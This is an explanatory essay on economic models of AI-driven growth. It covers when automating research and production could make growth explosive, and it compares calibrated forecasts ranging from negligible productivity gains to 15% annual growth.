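When λ/β is a third, automating research raises technology's long-run growth rate from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. Actual growth has been faster because the share of people working in research has risen, which cannot go on forever. With a constant population, growth still fades to zero. At Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of 0.6, automating research raises long-run growth from 0.6n to 1.5n. Growth becomes explosive only if λ/β is above 1.

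The transition could be much faster than the long-run outcome suggests. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers if software had been as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. The table shows what would happen if technology were growing 1% a year and total research effort then began to double every ten months, with λ/β equal to a third in both columns.

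| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology after 10 years | 5.3 times as advanced | 1.5 times |
| Technology after 20 years | 85 times | 7.7 times |
| Growth rate eventually reached | 32% a year | 32% a year |

Crowding has little effect on where growth ends up but a large effect on how soon it gets there. But we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data that Bloom and his co-authors use, so we can't tell whether both numbers are high or both are low.

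Research effort also could not double every ten months for long. Spending on information processing equipment is slightly under 2% of US GDP. If the doubling came entirely from buying more equipment at constant prices, this spending would equal all of today's GDP in less than five years. After that, further doublings would require cheaper chips, better software or a larger economy.

Trammell and Korinek think that a period with automated research and human production would probably not last, since faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do the rest of the work. Automating research could therefore raise growth permanently in practice, even though the formula gives only a temporary boom.

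### When machines do research and production

If machines also do the production, output is

Y = A × K^γ

where K now stands for every input that investment can increase, and γ is the returns to those inputs. At γ = 1, doubling them all doubles output. At γ = 0.7, it raises output by 62%. Research is paid for out of output, so research effort is proportional to Y.

Suppose a discovery makes every machine 10% more productive, and γ is 0.7. Output rises by 10%, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and these raise output further, until it is 37% higher. The economy can then fund 37% more research. With λ/β at 0.32, this is enough to keep technology growing at its old rate even if technology is 10.7% more advanced. Technology is only 10% more advanced, so growth speeds up slightly, and the next round starts at a faster pace. If γ is 0.6 instead, output ends up only 27% higher. The extra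 research can then sustain the old growth rate only if technology is no more than 7.9% more advanced. Since it is 10% more advanced, growth slows down.

The general condition follows from the same steps. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A^(1/(1 − γ)), and so is research effort. Putting this into the formula for research gives

g ∝ A^(λ/(1 − γ) − β)

Growth rises as technology improves if the exponent is positive, which means

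γ + λ/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth is explosive if λ/β is 0.32 and the returns to accumulable inputs, γ, exceed 0.68. Even if land earned 5% of income and nobody could make more of it, γ would be 0.95, well above that threshold.

The condition also covers partial automation when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. Then γ is the share of production that machines do, and the effective λ is λ times the share of research that machines do. The table gives the smallest λ/β that makes growth explosive.

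| Machines' share of production | Machines do half of research | Machines do all research |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (capital's share of US private business income in 2023) | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 68% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Under Bloom's estimate, automating research but leaving production as it is would fall well short of the condition. Under Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 0.6, doing so would just meet it. All the results in the table depend on σ being 1. If σ is lower, an explosion is impossible as long as humans do a fixed share of tasks.

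Meeting the condition says little about speed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power x, where

x = (γ + λ/β − 1) / (γ + 1/β)

The next table assumes that output grows 20% a year at first, that λ/β is 0.32 and that β is 3.

| Returns to accumulable inputs (γ) | Growth once output is ten times larger | Time until modelled output is infinite |
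|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% a year | 258 years |
| 0.8 | 26% a year | 47 years |
| 0.95 | 32% a year | 24 years |
| 1 | 35% a year | 21 years |

Just above the threshold, an economy is "explosive" in the mathematical sense but grows almost steadily for centuries. If growth started at 3% instead of 20%, every duration in the last column would be almost seven times as long. The starting rate depends on how cheap the machines are and how quickly they can build more machines, so an analysis of automated research still needs the earlier calculations about capital.

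### Feedback within AI research

The strongest feedback may occur within AI research rather than across the whole economy. If AI systems do AI research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, without anyone having to build a factory first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill define r as the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ/β for a single field. With a fixed number of chips, software progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

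| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 |
| AI software, after adjustments | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) |
| Chip technology, after adjustments | about 4 |

The estimates depend as much on adjustments as on data. The figure for AI software goes up because research produces new abilities as well as cheaper versions of old ones, and down because experiments need computing power. For chips, Davidson and colleagues start from 5 and reduce it to 3 because chip research needs more than researchers' thinking. They then double it because better chips also allow more capable models, and cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Trammell and Korinek also report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, but warn that some of the industry's progress may come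 from discoveries made elsewhere.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that the software loop alone would make AI progress accelerate. Their estimates are 65% for chip design alone, 80% for chip production alone and 90% for all three together. None of these estimates accounts for regulation or other obstacles that people might create.

A 50% chance that r is above 1 is consistent with very different outcomes. The table assumes a fixed number of chips, no crowding (λ = 1) and a first doubling of software efficiency in one year, which is about the recent pace.

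| r | Time for a thousandfold improvement in software |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6 years |
| 2.0 | 3 years |

Separate loops can also reinforce each other. The number of virtual researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip quality, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If software has an r of 0.6 and chips have an r of 0.5, a 10% rise in research effort eventually makes software 6% better and chips 5% better. Together these improvements allow about 11% more research, so progress accelerates even though neither loop would be enough alone.

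*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. Better chips, for example, speed up software research. Besides this technological feedback, there is an economic feedback in which research raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns that arise as ideas get harder to find.

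In one simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, machines do all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, so their assumptions would not allow a singularity nearly that soon.

A rough calculation with the figures above helps explain why automating even 5% of chip research could matter. If a sector's r scales with the share of its research that is automated, chip technology, with an r of 4, still contributes 0.2 when machines do 5% of the work. Software research, with an r of 0.85, would slow down on its own, but the extra 0.2 brings the total to 1.05, just above 1.

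The simulation is good evidence that, in a model of this kind, explosive growth doesn't require automating the whole economy. I put much less weight on the six-year figure. Some physical limit would stop growth before output became infinite. The date also depends on r for AI software, and within its plausible range a thousandfold improvement can take three years or a thousand years.

### Why Restrepo's model has no explosion

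Restrepo also adds research to his model of an economy with AGI, and finds faster growth without an explosion. Machines eventually do all the essential scientific work, as they do all the essential production. If computing power grows at rate q and λ is 1, output in the long run grows at

q × (1 + 1/β)

The first part comes from having more computing power, and the second from using it better. Suppose q is 30% a year and β is 3. If all computing power went into production, output would grow 30% a year. If it all went into science, output would grow 10%. Dividing it between the two gives 40%, because each discovery makes all the computing power used in production more valuable. With the saving preferences used earlier (δ = 2% and η = 2), the best long-run share for science is about 12%. An economy that starts out behind the scientific frontier should give science a larger share at first.

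Growth stays constant because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so an economy that becomes twice as productive does not build chips any faster. If the economy instead invested a constant share of output in computing, better technology would make computing power grow faster, which would speed up research. Restrepo's production function has constant returns to computing power, so γ is 1, and with such investment the condition for explosive growth would hold for any positive λ/β.

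His result therefore doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's. He notes that an explosion would require an exploding amount of computing power. His assumption is reasonable if spending more on chips can't make chip factories expand faster. That is hard to believe over decades, because the money for chips comes from output and an automated economy could also build the factories. Over a few years, it may be more accurate than assuming that investment turns into computing power at once.

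### Research that has to wait

In all these models, more research effort produces faster progress, even if returns diminish. But some research may have a maximum speed. A study of how a drug affects patients over five years takes five years, however many scientists analyse it, and an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. If much of research is like this, growth approaches a ceiling as effort increases, and automation only brings the economy to that ceiling sooner.

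This is another explanation for why growth has stayed near 2% while the number of researchers has grown greatly. It requires both λ and β to be close to zero, which the estimates of their ratio cannot rule out. Trammell and Korinek reply that the ceiling could rise with technology. For example, faster computers shorten simulations, and better instruments can shorten experiments. They admit that any estimate of how much it would rise is speculative.

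Crowding might also slow AI research less than human research. Spending more on human researchers adds separate brains that communicate slowly through speech and writing, whereas spending more on AI can buy larger systems with better internal connections. Trammell and Korinek also cite the argument that ideas get harder to find partly because a person can consider only a few existing ideas at once. By that argument, β would be lower for a large model that could consider many more. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern systems larger than those that produced today's estimates.

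### Bottleneck tasks in research

In 2025, the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) applied the cost disease to research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, he argues that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas.

The formulas for partial automation show how large the limit could be. Suppose machines make nine tenths of research tasks free, and σ between research tasks is 0.5. Effective research effort rises tenfold if the displaced researchers stay idle and a hundredfold if they move to the remaining tasks. But ideas get harder to find, so if λ/β is a third, technology ends up only 2.2 or 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If σ is 0.3, the figures are 1.4 and 3.0. These are large gains in the level of technology, but they fall far short of explosive growth.

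The calculation holds the share of automated tasks constant and leaves out how better technology speeds up further research. Both assumptions favour Benjamin Jones's conclusion. If machines keep taking over the remaining research tasks, the bottleneck keeps shrinking. This is how growth can explode in the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, even though tasks are complementary. The disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to automate the last research tasks. Laboratory work with animals or delicate materials might take longer to automate than mathematics or programming.

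### Data and experiments

Research also needs information about the world. Companies learn partly by making and selling things, and AI systems have improved by learning from the enormous amount of text and images people put online. If this kind of information complements research, many brilliant virtual scientists could run out of new information to learn from.

Trammell and Korinek point out that if the scarce information grows in proportion to the economy, research depends on output instead of on the number of virtual researchers. Better software alone then cannot start an explosion, since it does not produce the missing data. But once machines do production as well, output can grow quickly and produce more information. A shortage of data is therefore a strong objection to an explosion confined to software, but a weaker one to explosive growth in a fully automated economy.

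The shortage might also shrink. People learn most skills from far less data than AI systems need, perhaps a ten-thousandth as much. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the data needed to reach a given ability has roughly halved each year. If that continued, AI would learn as efficiently as people in about 13 years, and automated research could make this happen sooner.

Experiments on AI systems need computing power, which an automated research team could not increase just by thinking. If a company had ten times as many virtual researchers but the same chips, they could choose experiments more carefully, but they would still have to wait to test most of their ideas. The estimate of r for AI software includes a downward adjustment for this problem, but the right size of the adjustment is uncertain because the number of capable researchers at a company has never far exceeded what its chips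 could support.

### When faster innovation discourages innovators

A company that invents a better product usually profits from it until somebody invents a better one, a process economists call creative destruction. If an invention earns $10 million a year and lasts ten years, it can repay $100 million of research. If automated research lets rivals replace it after one year, it can repay only $10 million, and a $50 million project would lose money. In some growth models, this effect limits the rate of innovation no matter how cheap research becomes. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating one stage of research lowers growth, because it shortens the period in which inventors at the other stage can profit.

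Automation would reduce the cost of research too. If the $50 million project cost $5 million, it would be worth funding even if the profits lasted only one year. Governments and charities also fund research without expecting to profit from it, and a company that uses its own discoveries to build better AI does not depend on selling each one. Creative destruction therefore gives us more reason to doubt that private investment in research will rise steadily than to expect research to stop.

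Automating research may change which ideas companies pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models inventors as combining existing ideas, where combinations of very different ideas are riskier but more valuable. AI makes these distant combinations easier, so companies at first become more ambitious. Once AI does enough of the research, rivals can replace each invention so quickly that companies may prefer small, safe improvements. Total progress can still speed up because improvements come more often, but it can slow if they become small enough. Under some conditions, society would be better off if companies pursued more distant combinations than they do.

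The evidence the paper cites is mixed. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, perhaps partly because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner, but the range of topics under study narrowed by nearly 5%. By contrast, AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, led biologists to do more basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown.

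### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use AI for much of their own programming. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results. Google also completed one complex code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026 and that its engineers' output rose eightfold. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, notes that some observers take such changes as a sign that full automation is coming.

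More code does not necessarily mean faster research. Suppose that programming makes up 40% of the cost of AI research and becomes free, that the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5, and that programmers move to the other tasks. Research effort then rises 2.8-fold. If progress increases with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), it becomes only 1.7 times as fast, and it slows again as ideas get harder to find. Programming is also far from free as long as people have to direct and check it.

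Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 fits this picture. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

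A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. His account and the October report can both be true. AI may be doing research that people would otherwise have done, while harder problems offset the gain. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over a year. The October report is the better evidence on acceleration because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

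Measurements of what AI can do show a clearer speed-up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 Trammell and Korinek cited an estimate that this length doubled about every seven months. In a November 2026 report on the abilities that matter for AI research, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for tasks that mostly involve software. Public models had gone from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on programming and optimisation.

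AI systems can therefore do a growing share of the work in AI research, and they are getting better at it faster than before. But the number of chips and the money spent on AI have also grown quickly, and either could explain much of the acceleration. The length of a task is also not the same as the technology level A in the growth models, so halving the doubling time does not imply that r is above 1. To estimate r, a laboratory would have to keep its chips and staff the same and see whether progress kept accelerating, which few competing companies would want to do.

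## Why do calibrated models give such different growth forecasts?

Economists calibrate a model by choosing parameters that match data, so that it can predict growth rates for particular years. For AI, these predictions vary widely. In one 2026 paper's simulation, US growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075; in a scenario from another, it reaches 15% by 2030. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, and both divide production into tasks with σ below 1. Most of the difference comes from how quickly machines take over tasks. The value of σ and the amount of extra output reinvested in machines and research also contribute.

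### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti first measure how much of the past growth in US total factor productivity (TFP) came from machines taking over tasks, because a model that cannot account for past automation is a poor guide to the future.

The answer depends on what counts as a gain from automation. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly does not. If the machine's cost falls by 3.6% a year relative to the worker's, the relative cost halves in about 19 years. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth into two parts:

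TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers everything unrelated to automation, plus workers getting better at their tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than workers, in percentage points a year. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the averages are 1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Official statistics don't include the machines' lead, so Jones and Tonetti infer it. The effective productivity of labour grew 2.3% a year, partly because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, this concentration adds x/(1 − σ) to that growth rate. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the full 2.3%. That leaves nothing for the baseline, so the machines' lead must account for essentially all TFP growth.

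The inference holds only if newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Under this assumption, the lead is at least 3.6 points.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950. Machines would still have improved, but with σ below 1 their work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42% as it did. Once the share is near zero, better machines add almost nothing to growth. Stopping automation at its 1950 level would have removed at least 87% of later TFP growth.

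| US sector | TFP growth a year | Remaining tasks automated a year | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
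| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The figure for private business is higher than the others mainly because the freeze lasts longer, so capital's share has more time to shrink. Agriculture loses less because capital earns about two thirds of the sector's income, so capital's share has further to fall.

Estimates of automation's contribution to growth differ in other versions of this work. The January draft by Jones and Tonetti attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of economic growth at around half. The contribution is zero if automation is credited only with the savings at the moment a task is automated.

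### Dating automation with a language model

The automation rate x is the least reliable number in this calculation. No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rather than hiring research assistants to search the literature. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated the percentage of each task that machines did in different years. Across all tasks in private business, the estimates averaged 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

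The robustness checks vary both σ and the automation rate. These are the results for private business.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth a year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

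A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. Automation matters at every value of σ in the table, but the finding almost disappears when the automation rate is halved. A lead of 0.1 points would explain only about 3% of TFP growth, so the data would no longer imply that automation contributed much.

The rate would be half as high if machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 64%, rather than 81%, in 2023. An error of that size is plausible. ChatGPT could overstate the change by dividing mechanised work more finely than human work, such as by listing four steps of welding but only one task called "management". The list also leaves out tasks that appeared after 1950, to which many workers have moved. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple but makes the percentages hard to check.

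In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its error. This would reveal random mistakes, but not a bias that ChatGPT repeats every time.

### Three long-run futures

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A constant share of output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and workers a little. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and therefore research funding. Ideas also get harder to find, with λ/β set at a third. They assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, population grows 1% a year, and σ is 0.3.

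Machines have a larger advantage over people in some tasks than in others, and the long-run outcome depends on whether that advantage ever becomes large enough for machines to take over even the task where it is smallest.

| | Capital's long-run share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | 100% | explosive |
| People always keep 3% of tasks | 0% | 0.5% a year |
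| Automation is complete only in the limit | about 36% | steady or explosive, depending on the calibration |

In the second case, growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% for this rate partly by introspection. They argue that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

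The model has two calibrations. The first assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business, so machines' lead stays at 3.6 points. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three cases look almost the same for about 75 years. Whether people keep the last 3% of tasks eventually determines whether income nearly stagnates or becomes infinite, but it would hardly affect the growth that anyone now working will see.

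The second calibration assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Modelled income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The US economy has not grown nearly that fast since 2020, so this is a thought experiment about what would happen if machines began to improve at that rate. Starting the change in 2030 would delay the path by roughly ten years.

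These numbers are still changing. On historical patterns, the extra income in 2060 was 19% in the January draft, 13% in March and 15% in the slides Jones presented in May. Growth in 2040 under the computer calibration rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in May. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that a later version of the paper sets σ at 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so other changes to the calibration must have outweighed that effect.

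### Why 0.95 and 2.06 lead to different futures

When automation is complete only in the limit, the outcome depends on a measure of increasing returns that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which workers and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra output that becomes new machines. θ_L is 0.5 in both calibrations. θ_K is 4.13 for private business and 9.96 for computers, which makes Φ 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second.

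If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. For private business, this formula gives 19% a year. Under "business as usual", growth therefore eventually reaches almost ten times today's rate, but it rises so slowly that it is still 2.5% in 2075.

The 19% figure deserves little confidence, because the formula is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to 1. Long-run growth would be 9% at Φ = 0.90 and 49% at Φ = 0.98. Long-run growth is also proportional to population growth, so the 19% would fall to about 6% if n were 0.33% instead of 1%. If the population were constant, economic growth would eventually stop.

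Jones and Tonetti also approximate Φ from present data. They add workers' own improvement of 0.5% to x/(1 − σ) and divide the sum by output growth of 3%. The table applies this formula to other values of σ and x.

| Remaining tasks automated a year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical rate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
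| 4% (computers) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore make even the historical pattern explosive, although both values are common in the literature. But the explosion would be very distant. In a simplified version of the model, output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the present growth rate. With Φ at 1.3 and growth at 2%, that is 167 years. For the computer calibration it is 23 years, and in the full simulation the remaining weak links delay it to about 40. The pace of automation affects growth in the coming decades more than whether Φ is slightly above or below 1.

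### What economists know about σ

Most direct estimates of σ measure substitution between capital and labour. Sebastian Gechert and co-authors reviewed many earlier studies in 2022 and arrived at an average of 0.3, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021. Jones and Tonetti instead need σ between tasks, which should be lower because it excludes substitution through automation, so 0.3 is a sensible choice within their model.

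Existing estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, do not settle its value for AI. An estimate should be close to σ if firms had little time to automate during the period it covers, and well above σ if they had decades. Economists also measure small responses to modest price changes, while the models apply the result to work that becomes hundreds of times cheaper. Over a long period, firms can redesign a product to need less of an expensive task, but beyond some point they may be unable to reduce it further.

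Estimates of σ between groups of workers are closer to what the models need, but they vary more. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to Anders Humlum's 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates between occupations are above 1. They also use this σ between single performances of the same task, such as one contract reviewed by AI and another reviewed by a lawyer. Two such reviews seem much easier to substitute for each other than legal work and nursing are, so it is hard to see why one number should describe both.

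Jones and Tonetti also cite the falling income share of computers. In private business, it dropped from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect with σ below 1. But in the late 1990s the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% while computers were also getting cheaper. Either σ was above 1 for a while, or computers were taking over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the effect of falling prices. The second explanation fits their model, but it means that we can't infer σ from the computer share without knowing the pace of automation.

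This evidence best supports a value below 1, but it cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0.5, and that difference matters a great deal for large amounts of automation.

### From a tenth of a point to 15% growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates, less than 0.1 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year over a decade. It uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small cost saving in a task raises productivity by the saving multiplied by the task's share of spending. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% in tasks that made up 5% of spending, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year for ten years.

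Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year, questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimating a gain of 0.7 points a year. A gain of that size would follow if, say, AI cut costs by 35% in tasks that made up 20% of spending. The two estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much work AI will affect within ten years and how much it will reduce the cost of that work. σ barely affects the difference, because the theorem holds for small savings at any σ, and neither estimate depends on automated research or runaway reinvestment.

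Korinek and colleagues extend this approach to larger changes. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, and presents three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. For each scenario, they multiply the share of labour's tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it. The average cost saving then determines the gain in productivity.

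| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Actual use within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15% a year by 2030, labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and robots contribute nothing. The equations imply a productivity gain of about 13%. Most of the remaining growth comes from investment in machines for the newly automated tasks.

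In the extreme scenario, with wages and the price of capital held constant, changing only σ from 0.3 to 0.75 would raise the productivity gain from 12% to 14%. Complementarity has little effect when AI halves the cost of a task, but a very large effect when AI makes the task free. In this model, even very different values of σ therefore lead to similar forecasts for growth before 2030.

Automated research also matters little here. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI. A 30% larger research budget raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.7% to at most 2.2%, which adds little over a few years. The model leaves out any loop in which research improves AI itself, so it cannot produce anything like the six-year singularity that Davidson and his co-authors simulated. Korinek and colleagues accept that their figure for research is probably a lower bound.

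Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh looked further ahead in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. The outcome depends on how quickly this happens and on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Suppose the complexity machines can handle grows a thousandfold every decade. If the hardest human task is a million times more complex than what machines can do now, automation finishes in 20 years. If complexity has no limit, and each thousandfold advance halves the tasks left to people, a quarter of them remain after 20 years and 3% after 50. Wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep labor scarce by comparison.

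GATE, a model published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, relies more on reinvestment. Computing power and better algorithms determine which tasks AI can do, and the level of investment in both is determined within the model. Early automation raises output and the return on computing, which attracts more investment and leads to more automation. Adjustment costs slow this loop but do not prevent it. Jones and Tonetti keep investment at 20% of output however profitable machines become. In the simple AK model, doubling the saving rate doubles growth before depreciation is subtracted, so these different investment assumptions alone can lead to very different forecasts.

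| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points of extra TFP growth a year | AI affects few tasks within a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | AI affects more tasks or saves more on each |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Slow automation, with a low σ |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern | Near 10% growth by 2040 | Machines improve quickly everywhere |
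| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% growth by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| Korinek and Suh | Depends on when automation finishes | Speed of automation and the hardest tasks |
| GATE | Fast or explosive growth possible | Reinvestment in computing |

### Objections to the slow forecast

Dominic Coey and Peter McCluskey both argue that Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration tells us little about AI. Coey, writing in March about the January draft, finds nothing particularly "AI" about the model because it has no separate stock of AI ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. He also doubts that parameters estimated from the past 40 years will stay constant. For example, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, the difficulty of finding new ideas might not rise as quickly.

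A fairly small change of this kind would alter long-run growth. If β fell from 3 to 2 and nothing else changed, Φ for the historical pattern would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey offers only anecdotal evidence that such a change is under way, and he acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

He also suggests adding "digital labour", meaning AI workers that an economy can accumulate through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace workers perfectly within a task if they are productive enough. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that current machines do poorly, and the two sides disagree about whether they will be.

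McCluskey, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation. He attributes most of the gap to general-purpose robots, which he expects at least a decade earlier than Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration implies. He also says their data for individual sectors end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture the effect of recent AI.

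In his forecast, people's share of tasks falls from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030. For that to happen, machines would have to take over about 34% of the tasks people still do every year, about 20 times the historical rate of 1.7%.

McCluskey is right that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people do none of the essential work. But tasks that machines do can still be weak links, and he expects energy to limit growth in this way after 2030.

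### Rules and delays

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate without delay, but real firms often wait. For example, Rinehart (2026), citing the economic historian Paul David, noted in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee that American factories were not fully electrified until the 1940s. Electric light had reached the market about sixty years earlier. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that organisational and political change could itself be a weak link.

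Korinek and colleagues are unusual in separating what AI can do from how much people use it. If AI became as capable as in their extreme scenario but use stayed at the modest scenario's 20%, the productivity gain by 2030 would be about 4% instead of 13%. Slow adoption alone could therefore remove about two thirds of the gain.

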